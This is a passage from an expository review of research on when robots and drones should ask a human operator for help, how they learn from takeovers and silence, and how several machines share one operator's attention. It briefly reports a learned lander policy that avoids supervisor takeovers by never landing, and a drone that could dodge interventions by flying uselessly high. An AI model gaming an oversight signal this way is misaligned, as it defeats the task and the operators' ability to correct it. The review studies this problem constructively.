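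To measure how much workload questions create, the researchers ran an online study with 106 people. Fourteen had limited mobility, three were occupational therapists who simulated limited mobility, and 89 had no limitations. Participants answered questions from a "robot" every one or two minutes while adding numbers, transcribing a video or doing nothing else. They had to name a food, draw a box around it or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up, and each kind of question had easy and hard versions. After every question, they rated their workload on a shortened NASA-TLX. The researchers combined the ratings for mental demand, time pressure and effort into a score from 0 to 1.

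They then fitted a linear model of workload:

WL(t) = γ WL(0) + Σ wᵢ · q(t − i) + w₀

WL(0) is the workload at the start, and q(t − i) describes any question the robot asked i steps earlier, where each step lasts ten seconds. The description includes the question's difficulty, the kind of answer it needed and the distraction task. The weights γ, wᵢ and w₀ come from the data.

The model's predictions were rough. For people without limitations, the typical error was about 0.24, while the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.29. Including earlier questions hardly improved the predictions, even when those questions went back five minutes. Questions a minute or more apart may not add to the burden, or people may have rated only the question they had just answered. The model therefore can't show whether the twentieth question of a shift is more tiring than the first.

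LinUCB-QG compares the predicted workload with a measure of how much the robot could lose by acting alone:

G = highest plausible success rate of the second-best action − lowest plausible success rate of the best action

The program asks the operator a question when G > w × WL, where WL is the operator's predicted workload and w sets how much workload matters. Suppose a drone estimates that a double pass will succeed 70% of the time, give or take 20 points, and a single pass 60%, give or take 30. G is the top of the single pass's range minus the bottom of the double pass's range, or 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. With w = 1, the program asks if the predicted workload is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5. If experience narrows both margins to 5 points, G falls to zero and the program stops asking about this choice.

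Nineteen people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, then tested the method with a real robot and plates of banana, carrot and melon. The researchers compared it with LinUCB, which works in the same way but never asks, and with a robot that always asks.

| Average per plate of three pieces | Never asks | LinUCB-QG | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces picked up | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Questions | 0 | 1.74 | 3 |
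| Change in workload score | −0.02 | +0.21 | +0.39 |

LinUCB-QG picked up 26% more food than the robot that never asked, and raised workload by 47% less than the robot that always asked. Both differences were statistically significant. LinUCB-QG mostly asked about the banana, the hardest food to pick up.

LinUCB-QG reduced workload almost entirely by asking fewer questions. Workload rose by about 0.12 per question with LinUCB-QG and 0.13 when the robot always asked. The test could hardly have shown any benefit from asking at better times, because participants had no distraction task and the program set everyone's starting workload at 0.5. The questions were also all of one easy type, so the predicted burden of a question could change only slightly, in response to recent questions. The experiment supports asking only when the robot is unsure, but it didn't test whether a program can track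 a person's changing workload.

The best policy also depends on how much the user values success relative to effort. In simulations, a robot that never asked usually scored best when success had a low weight, and one that always asked scored best when the weight was high. LinUCB-QG scored best only at intermediate weights, and not in every case.

### From the dinner table to the drone search

The first thing to change for a drone operator is the unit of cost. A workload rating doesn't show how long a drone will wait, but queueing theory can estimate this. If a question occupies a free operator for x seconds, including recovery, the total extra waiting it causes for drone requests is on average

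λx² / (2(1 − ρ))

where λ is now the number of drone requests per second and ρ is the utilisation they produce. The table applies this to a question that takes 16 seconds with recovery.

| Drone requests | Utilisation | Extra waiting per question |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | 4% | 0.2 s |
| One every 40 seconds | 60% | 8 s |
| One every 30 seconds | 80% | 21 s |

The same question causes about a hundred times more delay in the busiest case than in the quietest, even though the operator is free when it appears. If the program assumed a fixed delay of 8 seconds per question, its estimate would be 36 times too high in the quiet period and less than half the true delay in the busy one. It would therefore withhold useful questions when they would cause almost no delay, and ask too many when drones are most likely to be kept waiting. The estimate should depend on how often requests are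 arriving, which the console can measure.

The formula also changes the earlier assessment of short and long questions. Because x is squared, a 25-second ranking causes 2.4 times as much waiting as a 16-second comparison but provides only 2.1 times as many bits. The ranking provides more bits per second of the operator's time, but the comparison provides slightly more per second that drones spend waiting.

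The way an answer is valued also needs to change. G measures how likely the robot is to choose the wrong action, but not how serious the mistake would be. A drone might be as unsure about flying under a power line as the feeding robot is about picking up a piece of banana, but a crash could do far more harm than dropped food. Developers would need to multiply G by the seriousness of the mistake. They would also need to count an answer's benefit to later missions, whereas the feeding robot uses each answer immediately.

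If the program misjudges how much a question burdens the operator, it may withhold questions that matter for safety. Operators are often busiest just when the drones face unfamiliar choices, for instance in bad weather. If the program overestimates the burden of answering in bad weather, it will stop asking then and never collect the data that would correct the error. Developers can reduce this risk by having the program ask a few questions at random in low-stakes situations at every level of workload, and by logging every question it withholds as too burdensome so that someone can review it.

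Any question that a drone needs answered before it can continue safely should also be exempt from limits based on predicted workload. The drone should send it as an ordinary request and wait in a safe place. The exemption has to be narrow, because exempt questions add to the operator's workload even when it is already high.

Not asking for help can also increase workload. In an experiment in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), people supervised a robot while sorting objects into categories. A program learned to send alerts mainly when the robot was unlikely to recover on its own and help was likely to make a difference. NASA-TLX scores were significantly lower with these alerts than with either fixed-threshold alerts or no alerts. Without alerts, people probably had to keep checking whether the robot had stopped or was going over the same ground again. LinUCB-QG assumes that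 not asking adds nothing to the person's workload. That is unreasonable for a request for help, but reasonable for a question about which search pattern is better, since the operator won't go looking for that question.

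## Can takeovers, corrections and reactions replace explicit answers?

Operators already step in when a drone goes wrong, and each intervention reveals something about what they want. If a program could learn enough from these interventions, developers could stop asking operators questions that take 16 seconds each to answer. Collecting this feedback seems to require no extra work from the operator, who would have taken over anyway.

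Learning from takeovers still requires someone to watch closely enough to catch the mistakes. For most of a shift the operator doesn't take over, so the learning algorithm also needs a way to interpret the operator doing nothing.

### Three readings of a takeover

Suppose a drone flies down a ravine towards a power line, and the operator takes control, climbs and flies around the line. A learner can record this in three ways.

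| Reading | What the learner records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | In this position, climb | The operator may have flown badly |
| Penalty | What the drone did just before the takeover was bad | Nothing shows what it should have done |
| Preference | Climbing was better than carrying on | Both actions may have been poor |

HG-DAgger, a standard method of learning from demonstrations, trains the policy to copy what people do during takeovers. This works badly when the machine is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026) describes tests where people took over a humanoid robot as it put bread in a toaster or erased a whiteboard. Even skilled operators often hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adapted to its posture. On both tasks, a policy trained with HG-DAgger did worse than one trained only on ordinary demonstrations, and it often hesitated too. A drone operator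 who has just switched from another drone also needs a few seconds to get oriented. If the drone hovers near power lines during that time, a learner that copies everything will learn to hover there.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) treats each takeover as a penalty. The program gets a reward of −1 for the step before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and it learns to avoid the penalties through ordinary reinforcement learning. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision. Copying the driver teaches the car to brake hard, whereas penalising the takeover teaches it to avoid getting so close to a collision. The supervisor only has to recognise a mistake, which is often easier than correcting it well.

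In simulation, RLIF worked even with very poor teachers. On a walking task where a good expert scores about 100, a teacher that scored about 20 trained a policy that scored 103. HG-DAgger reached only 12 with the same teacher. When the takeovers came at random moments, the RLIF policy scored 19, so most of the useful information was in their timing. With a person supervising, a real robot arm learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded in every test.

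However, avoiding takeovers is the same as doing the job well only if the supervisor objects to everything that is wrong. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a lunar lander with a supervisor that stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. A policy trained with RLIF avoided the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never landed. A search drone could likewise avoid takeovers, but fail to find anyone, by flying high over open moor.

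Their alternative, RIFT, also penalises the policy for moving away from the one it started with. Each step scores

−φ − ωD

where φ is the chance of a takeover, D measures how far the new policy departs from the old one, and ω sets the balance. If the old policy sometimes landed, this pulls the new one towards landing safely. RIFT did better than RLIF in most tests, especially when the takeovers carried little information. It also coped with late takeovers, which made RLIF worse, and a busy operator's takeovers will often be late. But it depends on having a starting policy that already reflects the task, and Pronovost and colleagues tested it only with simulated supervisors.

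### Takeovers as preferences

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) treats each takeover as several comparisons. In its driving simulation, the screen shows where the car will be over the next second if it continues as it is. An operator who foresees a crash takes over with a gamepad. The learner then records the operator's action as better than the car's, both at the current position and at the next few predicted positions. One takeover therefore teaches the policy about dangerous positions that the car never reached.

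The learner then adjusts the policy to make these preferences likely under

P(person's action preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log π(a_person) − log π(a_car))))

where π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in that position. This is the usual choice model with log π in place of the reward, so the method needs no separate reward model. Here β is a fixed setting of 0.1 and not an estimate of the person's reliability. The policy also learns to copy the person's actions directly.

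The number of predicted positions matters because a steering correction that is right now may be wrong half a second later. Using too many positions therefore trains the learner on false preferences, though using too few gives it too little information about the danger ahead. Four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best for driving.

After training with a real person supervising, the policy completed 76% of test drives, compared with 95% for a human driver. The person controlled the car for 2,900 of the 10,000 training steps. The best earlier method completed 46% of test drives and needed 4,900 steps of human control. In a separate test with a simulated driver, removing the preferences and keeping only the copying cut the success rate from 81% to 42%, so showing people the forecast does not explain all of the improvement.

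These counts of human effort leave out the time spent watching. The whole session took 12 minutes, and the person had to follow the forecast even while the car drove itself. An operator who watched one drone this closely would have to neglect the other three.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, used preferences to train a real robot arm. Whenever a person overrode the arm, the program stored the person's action as preferred and the arm's proposed action as rejected. Such a preference can become outdated as the arm improves, so the program learns a weight g for each situation. In situations where people have intervened, it trains g towards

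g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q(a_person) − Q(a_arm))))

where Q is the program's estimate of future reward after an action, and a_arm is what the arm would do now. If the person's action is better by 2, the target is 0.88. If the arm's action has become better by 2, it is 0.12. In situations without takeovers, training pushes g towards zero, which limits how far a preference spreads to places where nobody expressed one.

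| Task | OHP-RL | Best other method | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell from above | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Push a ball | 70% | 46% | 26% |
| Move a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 12% |

The table gives success rates measured after training, when the systems ran without human help. Mo and colleagues report that people also intervened less than with the other methods, but they show this as curves without totals, so it's hard to say how much work the method saved.

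On the sandbag task, people normally moved the arm to a position from which it could continue the job. In another test they only moved it somewhere safe, and the success rate fell from 68% to 52%. The success rate of a rival method that relies more on copying people fell from 66% to 30%. Similarly, an operator supervising three other drones will often just pull a drone clear of danger and leave it there.

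But OHP-RL can't replace explicit answers by itself, because it also needs a reward for completing the task. In these tests, an image classifier supplied that reward when it recognised success. When the researchers trained the arm on preferences without that reward, success at pressing the bell fell to 34%. A classifier could perhaps recognise a missing walker, but there is no obvious way for one to recognise whether a drone searched a ravine properly, which is why the developers want feedback. Cai and colleagues' method doesn't need a reward for completing the task, though they tested it only in simulation.

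### What sets off a takeover?

Luo and colleagues' model of takeovers assumes that people step in when the machine's current action is clearly worse than their own would be. The probability of a takeover is high if

Q(a_person) − Q(a_machine) > δ

and low otherwise, where δ is how much error the person tolerates. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, compared this model with real behaviour. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps in total. The researchers had trained strong policies on the same tasks, which let them estimate how good each action was and how promising each situation was.

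By these estimates, the robot's actions were about as good in moments when people intervened as in other moments. The difference was in the preceding steps, when progress had stalled or reversed. The researchers therefore proposed that a takeover becomes likely when

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

where V measures how promising the situation is and δ is now the least progress the person will accept.

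On held-out data, this rule identified 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for the rule based on the current action. It was still a weak predictor, because only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions (11% for the current-action rule). According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. If they were instructed to do this, the instructions may explain part of the result.

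If people do react to stalled progress, a penalty on the last step can punish the wrong action. Suppose a drone circles the same gully for a minute, then turns towards an unsearched slope just as the operator loses patience and takes over. The penalty falls on the turn, the drone's one good decision. Reinforcement learning passes some of the penalty back to the circling, but it starts from the turn. The learner also needs a record of what the drone had been doing, because the drone's current position and action can't explain the takeover. The operator wouldn't have objected to the same turn a minute earlier.

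The corrections were often poor. The actions people took during takeovers implied taking 3.2 times as many steps to reach the goal as the best action would, compared with 1.9 times for planned demonstrations. About 30% of takeovers set the robot back. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a learner that always preferred the person's action would often have been wrong. These figures may somewhat understate the quality of the corrections, since grasping an object from the left can score poorly when judged by a policy that learned to grasp it from the right.

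Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method treats corrections as hints about what to try. It gives a bonus to actions taken during a takeover, but stops the bonus from spreading back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack. The robot trained with their method succeeded in 50% of attempts after 17 takeovers, while one trained with a method that combined copying with reinforcement learning never succeeded after 36. Like OHP-RL, Teegavarapu and colleagues' method needs a reward for completing the task.

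The choice of simulated supervisor also changed which learning methods looked best. RLIF had strong results with simulated supervisors, but it failed to learn within the training time when four real people supervised two simulated tasks. Results with simulated supervisors are therefore weak evidence about how a method would work with a drone operator.

### What does silence mean?

RLIF gives every step without a takeover the highest possible reward, so in effect it treats inaction as approval. But an operator who does nothing may approve, may not have noticed a problem, or may have noticed it but been busy with something more urgent.

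Some operators don't intervene even when monitoring is their job. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024) describes pilot experiments in which remote operators followed a conversation between a person and an automated listener. The operators were supposed to take over if the conversation broke down or the person lost interest. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers suggest that operators were unfamiliar with the system, felt rude interrupting, or could not tell when to step in.

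Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose 20% of the drones' passes over ravines are bad. The operator never takes over during a good pass, and takes over during a bad one with probability n. If there is no takeover, the probability that the pass was bad is

P(bad | silence) = 0.2(1 − n) / (0.2(1 − n) + 0.8)

The last column of the table assumes that the drone flew the same pattern three times, that the pattern is either always good or always bad, and that the operator had a separate chance to notice each time.

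| Chance of noticing and acting, n | Probability of bad after one silent pass | After three silent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| 0.3 | 14.9% | 7.9% |

One silent pass is good evidence that the drone flew well if n is 0.9, but it takes between six and seven to provide the same evidence if n is 0.3. A learner that assumes 0.9 when n is actually 0.3 will rate the pattern as almost certainly good after three silent passes, when there is still about a one in twelve chance that it is bad. That chance is even higher if the operator was busy with another drone during all three passes.

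A low n also makes takeovers less informative. If the operator also takes over during 5% of good passes, for example to make room for a helicopter, a pass with a takeover has an 82% chance of being bad when n is 0.9, but a 60% chance when n is 0.3.

The console can help by separating busy moments from free ones. Suppose the operator is busy 60% of the time, misses every bad pass while busy, and catches 75% of them while free. The operator then catches 0.4 × 0.75, or 30%, of bad passes overall, so n is 0.3. Silence leaves the probability of a bad pass at 20% if the operator was busy but lowers it to 5.9% if the operator was free, so a learner should ignore silence from busy moments. The 75% is harder to determine, because an operator with no open requests may still have lost track of a drone, as Cummings and Mitchell's participants often did. Developers could estimate it by adding known mistakes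 to simulated missions and counting how many each operator catches while free.

Without such a correction, a learner can rank behaviours in the wrong order, as it can when a busy operator approves by default. Suppose 10% of moor passes and 40% of ravine passes are bad, but the operator catches 90% of the bad moor passes and only 20% of the bad ravine passes. Takeovers are then slightly more common over the moor (9% against 8%). Dividing each takeover rate by the share of bad passes caught recovers the true rates, just as weighting corrects for missing ratings.

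### The robot's record changes the corrections

People's corrections also depend on what they have come to expect of the robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes 64 times. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and 25% for the others. The researchers also varied whether its movements were direct, exaggerated to reveal the target early ("legible"), or misleading about the target.

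When the movements were direct or legible, people corrected the more competent robot about a second earlier on average, with around 15% of the movement left rather than 5%. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. If so, an operator may object to smaller errors as the drones improve, and a learner that assumes a fixed tolerance would misjudge how serious those errors are. The analysis treats about 1,950 corrections from 60 people as independent, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are. Legible movements had no clear effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed.

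The paper also reports that people missed 11.3% of the less competent robot's failures but only 2.8% of the more competent one's. These figures don't fit the design. Each person with the less competent robot saw 48 planned failures and 16 planned successes, so missing 11.3% of the failures would mean that about a quarter of the trials people left alone were failures. The paper gives this share as 4.1%. The numbers fit if the two measures were swapped. People would then have missed 7.1% of the more competent robot's failures and 4.1% of the less competent one's, which would reverse the finding and suggest that people are less watchful with a robot that usually succeeds.

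The swap also reverses the paper's advice to distrust silence more when the robot is competent. About 11% of the trials where people didn't intervene would have been failures with the less competent robot, compared with 3% with the more competent one, because the competent robot failed less often. With either robot, people caught more than 90% of failures when they were watching one robot and had nothing else to do. An operator supervising four drones would almost certainly catch fewer.

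### Who decides when to hand over control?

In most of these methods, the person decides when to take over. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calls this human-gated learning and objects that it requires constant watching, which is impractical for someone supervising several robots. In robot-gated learning, the robot requests the takeover. The person can do other work between requests, but each one interrupts that work.

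The same group's *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple formula for the burden on the person:

B = L × C + D

C is the number of switches between human and machine control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time the person spends in control. Suppose an operator controls a drone for 20 seconds in total and each switch takes 10 seconds. Ten two-second takeovers involve 20 switches and take 220 seconds, including switching time. Two ten-second takeovers involve four switches and take 60 seconds.

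LazyDAgger therefore aims for fewer, longer takeovers. The robot asks for help when it predicts that its action would differ from the person's by more than a set threshold, and takes control back only when the actual difference falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds keeps control from passing back and forth when the difference hovers around a single value. In simulations where a computer program acted as the supervisor, LazyDAgger reduced switches of control by 60% on average compared with SafeDAgger, an earlier robot-gated method.

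ThriftyDAgger triggers a request for help when a situation is unfamiliar, meaning that several versions of the policy disagree about what to do, or risky, meaning that the robot's estimated chance of success is low. The person sets a budget, such as 10% of the time, and the program uses past experience to set thresholds so that the riskiest 10% and the least familiar 10% of situations trigger requests. The budget is only approximate, because requests could cover 20% of situations if the two groups don't overlap.

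Ten people tested ThriftyDAgger while looking after three simulated robots and doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, they did 58% better on the concentration task and the robots did 80% better on theirs. This is more relevant to the drone search than most of the evidence on takeovers because the participants had two jobs, but the sample was small. In Cai and colleagues' driving test, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 45% of the time, against 46% for the best earlier human-gated method, and the person controlled the car for about a third fewer steps.

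However, a robot can ask for help only with problems it can detect. A drone that flies too fast for its camera to show a person may be in a familiar situation and predict success, so it never asks, but a watching operator might spot the mistake. It would be sensible for drones to request help with the problems they can detect and for operators to check occasionally for those they can't.

In more recent work, software provides much of the help. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a program decides whether a robot arm should follow its learned policy, return to a demonstrated path or run a scripted routine. Across five tasks, people intervened for 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method that relies on human corrections. The robot's success rate was 90%, compared with 84% for HIL-SERL. People could still take over as a safety measure.

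This could greatly reduce an operator's workload, but it also removes most of the feedback. When the robot learned to fold a towel, people did not intervene. The method can work with so little human input because it has a reward for completing the task and demonstrations to follow. Neither would show that the operator now prefers speed because the walker is diabetic.

Silence may become less informative as it becomes more common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which is mainly about people supervising AI agents that write code, warns that people who seldom need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing and then struggle to fix even simple problems. If the same happens with drone operators, n will fall as the drones improve and silence comes to make up nearly all of the record.

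### Faces and brain signals

Some researchers hope to learn from reactions that people don't intend as feedback. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) found that people teaching a robot sometimes smiled or nodded when it acted correctly, and frowned or looked away when it made a mistake. But some people were much more expressive than others, and reactions did not always match what the robot had done. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) proposes using recorded data to learn how reactions relate to reward, for use when explicit feedback is rare or unavailable. It warns that the learned relationship may fail for people poorly represented in the data. Sale and colleagues' webcam program for estimating workload was also much less accurate on new people.

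Brain signals might reveal reactions that don't show on the face. When people notice an error, including one made by a machine, an EEG often shows a characteristic change, called an error-related potential, within about half a second. The operator would only have to wear the electrodes. But the signal depends on the operator noticing the error, so its absence could mean either that the system made no error or that the operator missed it.

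Even an apparently accurate detector would raise many false alarms, because mistakes are rare. Suppose 5% of a drone's manoeuvres are mistakes, and a detector flags 80% of mistakes and 20% of everything else. It would flag 23% of manoeuvres, of which only 17% would be mistakes. A learner that penalised every flagged manoeuvre would mostly punish good flying. The detector could still help to choose which manoeuvres to ask the operator about, since those it flags would be more than three times as likely to be mistakes as manoeuvres chosen at random.

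The program also has to work out what the operator reacted to. Someone watching a single robot is probably reacting to that robot, but a drone operator may be looking at one drone while frowning at a radio message about another, or at the weather forecast. Eye tracking would show where the operator was looking but not what they were thinking about. A takeover at least identifies the drone, and an answer to a question also identifies the manoeuvre.

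Collecting these signals at work also raises objections. The EMPATHIC paper lists privacy breaches and discrimination among the risks of its approach. A camera that records frowns for a reward model also records tiredness, boredom and irritation with colleagues, which an employer could use to judge the operator. Operators can ignore a question, but they can't easily stop reacting, and they may feel unable to refuse to be recorded if their job depends on it. Those who know about the camera may also keep a straight face, which would make the data less useful.

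EU law may rule out some of these systems. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work from their faces or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Training a better search policy may not count as a safety reason, and developers would have to argue that interpreting a frown as disapproval isn't inferring an emotion. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so operators in defence projects would depend on other rules for protection.

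## How should several machines share one operator's attention?

Most of the methods described so far for choosing questions assume one machine and one person. Suppose each of the four drones decides independently when to ask, using a rule like LinUCB-QG's. If fog over the hill makes all four uncertain at once, all four ask. Each question takes 16 seconds, including recovery, so the last drone waits 48 seconds and the four wait 96 seconds in total. None of the four programs accounted for this waiting, because each counted only the burden of its own question.

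Requests are likely to pile up because the drones run the same policy in the same weather, and several requests may even contain the same question. Avoiding this requires a controller that monitors all the drones and selects which ones send requests.

### Check the records, ask or carry on

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model this problem for one person who oversees several AI agents. Each agent has one task and lacks one piece of information. It can search existing records, ask the person, or carry on with the parts of the task that don't depend on that information. A drone that doesn't know whether it may cross a farm boundary could check the mission plan, ask the operator, or finish its current sweep first.

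In each short period, an agent can either check the records once or do one unit of other work. The person is available with probability *a* and answers at most one question per period. An agent can keep checking or working after asking a question, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

Each failed check makes the next one less promising. If the records contain the answer with probability p, and a check finds an answer that is there with probability α, then after k failures the next check succeeds with probability

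q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, this falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two.

The controller tries to minimise the expected total of four costs.

| Cost | When it applies | In the drone search |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, w | Every period until the task is complete | High for a drone hovering over a possible sighting |
| Checking, c | Every check of the records | Computing and battery |
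| Notification, κ | Every question sent, even if the agent later withdraws it | The alert distracts the operator |
| Answering, η | Every answer | The operator's time |

Under the model, an agent with other work to do should often ask early rather than put it off. Suppose that w, κ and η are 1, c is 0.1, and the person is available half the time. There is a 50% chance that the answer is in the records, and a single check will find it if it is. An agent with nothing else to do should check first and ask only if that fails, so the person has to answer 50% of the time. An agent with one unit of work left should ask at once, because an answer can arrive while it works. The person then answers 75% of the time.

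In the same example, the option to withdraw questions lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, but again raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. If the developers have set η even slightly too low, that small reduction does not justify making a drone operator answer more often.

### A third drone can reverse the order

A simple controller would score each waiting question based on the drone's own situation and send the operator the highest-scoring one. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021) develops a sophisticated version of this approach for people helping teams of robots. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal in their model.

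The proof uses an example with three tasks, which could belong to three drones. The operator is always available, the drones have no other work, and one check shows whether the records contain the answer. The penalty is 0.01 for a check and 0.05 each for notification and answering.

| Drone | Delay cost per period | Chance that the records hold the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
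| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B, suppose the operator answers A first while B checks the records. The first period costs 5 for delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the check. B's check fails 90% of the time, and B then needs another period and an answer, which cost 1.10. The expected total is 5.11 + 0.9 × 1.10 = 6.10. If the operator answers B first while A checks, the expected total is 5.11 + 0.25 × 4.10, or about 6.14, so A should go first.

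With C also waiting, the expected total is 7.65 if A goes first and 7.36 if B does, so B should go first. A will probably find its own answer while the operator is with B, which frees the operator for C in the next period, whereas if A goes first, B and C will probably both still need the operator. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score computed for each drone separately can't give the right order both with and without C.

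### A price for each pair

Finding the best plan for many agents takes too much computation, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy instead solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The price of sharing a person between tasks i and j is

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

where Vᵢⱼ is the lowest expected cost when the two tasks share one person, and Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the lowest costs when each has its own. The policy estimates the future cost of the whole group by adding up all the single-task costs and all the prices. In each period, it chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

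Suppose that only drones A and B are waiting, that the records hold nothing for either, and that the operator is available in half of all periods. Ignore the costs of notification and answering. If each drone had its own operator, both would wait two periods on average, at a cost of 8 for A and 2 for B. If they share one operator who answers A first, B waits four periods on average and the total cost rises from 10 to 12. Answering B first would raise it to 18. When neither drone can find its own answer or do other work, sharing always adds the smaller delay cost per period divided by *a*, which here is 1/0.5 = 2.

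The price also affects whether a drone should check the records. Suppose the operator is away this period and B can make one check, which has a penalty of 0.9 and a 30% chance of success. If B has an operator to itself, a successful check would save it two periods of waiting. The check is then worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than 0.9, so B should wait. If B is behind A in the queue, success also removes the price of 2, so the check is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and B should make it.

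The pairwise policy is optimal if at most two agents still lack information. If every answer has to come from the person because no check can succeed, the policy's objective value is at most twice the minimum. For larger groups that can still find answers themselves, Wang and colleagues prove a bound only under a condition that takes about as much computation to verify as solving the whole problem.

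They compared the policy with the exact optimum in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Average saving from using the pairwise policy instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | – |
| The same method without prices | 1.24% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Check once, then ask | 43.1% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 30.6% |

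The pairwise policy therefore cost 18% to 31% less than the three common rules. But the second row shows that most of the saving came from weighing checks, questions and other work properly, while pricing the operator's attention added only about 1%. The prices matter more in larger groups. They saved 2.3% in simulations with four tasks and 12.1% in those with 48. An operator with four drones would gain little from them, at least by this measure.

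Wang and colleagues also tested the policy with agents built on the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, which had to choose suppliers while a script played the manager. When checks were expensive, the prices saved 11.2% on average if the manager was available in a quarter of periods, and nothing if the manager was always available. The 11.2% is uncertain because each setting had ten cases and the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, though the model had predicted a similar 9.4%.

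### From answering tasks to training a reward model

The model assumes the person's answers are always correct. But a busy drone operator makes mistakes, so asking a question sooner may get a worse answer.

It also assumes that the operator is equally likely to be available in every period, regardless of earlier periods. In practice, an operator who is busy in one period is more likely to be busy in the next. For an operator who is busy half the time, the chance of four busy periods in a row is 6% if periods are independent, but 26% if a busy operator has an 80% chance of still being busy in the next period. When the controller underestimated availability by 0.2, its average gap from the optimum rose to 0.74% and its worst gap to 10.3%, and the version without prices did better.

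In the model, an answer completes one task and has no further use. This is the biggest difference from reward learning, where a comparison of two search patterns completes no task but may improve every later flight. Developers could enter the comparison as a task with a very low penalty for delay, so that it usually waited behind the drones' requests. But the model requires every task to finish eventually, so the controller could never drop a question that wasn't worth asking.

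### Learning which robot needs help

Robotics researchers had already studied how to divide a person's attention while also training the robots. In Swamy, Reddy and colleagues' *Scaled Autonomy* (2019), a program learns from the operator's own choices of which robot to help. It assumes that the operator picks robot i with probability

P(i) = exp(φ(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(sⱼ))

where φ(s) is a learned score for how useful it would be to take over a robot in situation s. This is the usual choice model with more than two options. The operator first looks after four robots, few enough to watch properly. The program then applies the learned scores to twelve robots and switches the operator to the one with the highest score.

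In simulation, the program agreed with the simulated operator's true preference 79% of the time. The figure was 32% for a simpler program that treated every robot the operator hadn't chosen as not needing help. The difference matters for drone logs because an operator who helps one drone may think another needs help almost as badly.

Twelve people then guided twelve simulated robots past hazards in a video game. The robots did significantly better when the program chose which one each person controlled than when people chose by hand. But when the researchers retrained the robots on what people did while in control, the improvement over choosing by hand was not significant (p = 0.59), so directing attention to where it helps immediately did not clearly produce better training data.

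In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) extended the problem to several supervisors and a fleet of robots that share one policy. They measured success by the return on human effort, which is roughly the number of tasks the fleet completes per unit of human time, adjusted for the numbers of people and robots. Their best method sends people first to robots that are stuck, then to those that are uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training, it instead leaves stuck robots idle so that people can spend their time demonstrating the task to the others.

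With 100 simulated robots and 10 computer programs as supervisors, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. With four real robot arms pushing blocks and two human supervisors, it was only slightly better. Hoque and colleagues suggest this is partly because people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. A robot trained on their choices becomes uncertain about which action to take, although either would do.

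Maximizing the return on human effort is also risky in a drone search. A fleet that completes 100 tasks with 10 hours of help has a higher return than one that completes 150 with 20 hours, but the second may be the one that finds the walker. The simulations also assumed that supervisors always know what is going on and switch between robots instantly, which leaves out much of the time and attention that interruptions take from a real operator.

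Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *IIFL* (2023) allows for supervisors who would do the task differently. *HELP* (2026) reduces switching by splitting the work between two people, one who watches and resets the robots on site and another who takes control of them remotely. In *ARMADA* (2025), a program detects failures and calls for help. After two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate (the share of time under human control, or a similar measure) fell by 23.3 percentage points. An earlier method's rate fell by 8.8 points, but from a lower starting level.

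### When one answer serves a whole fleet

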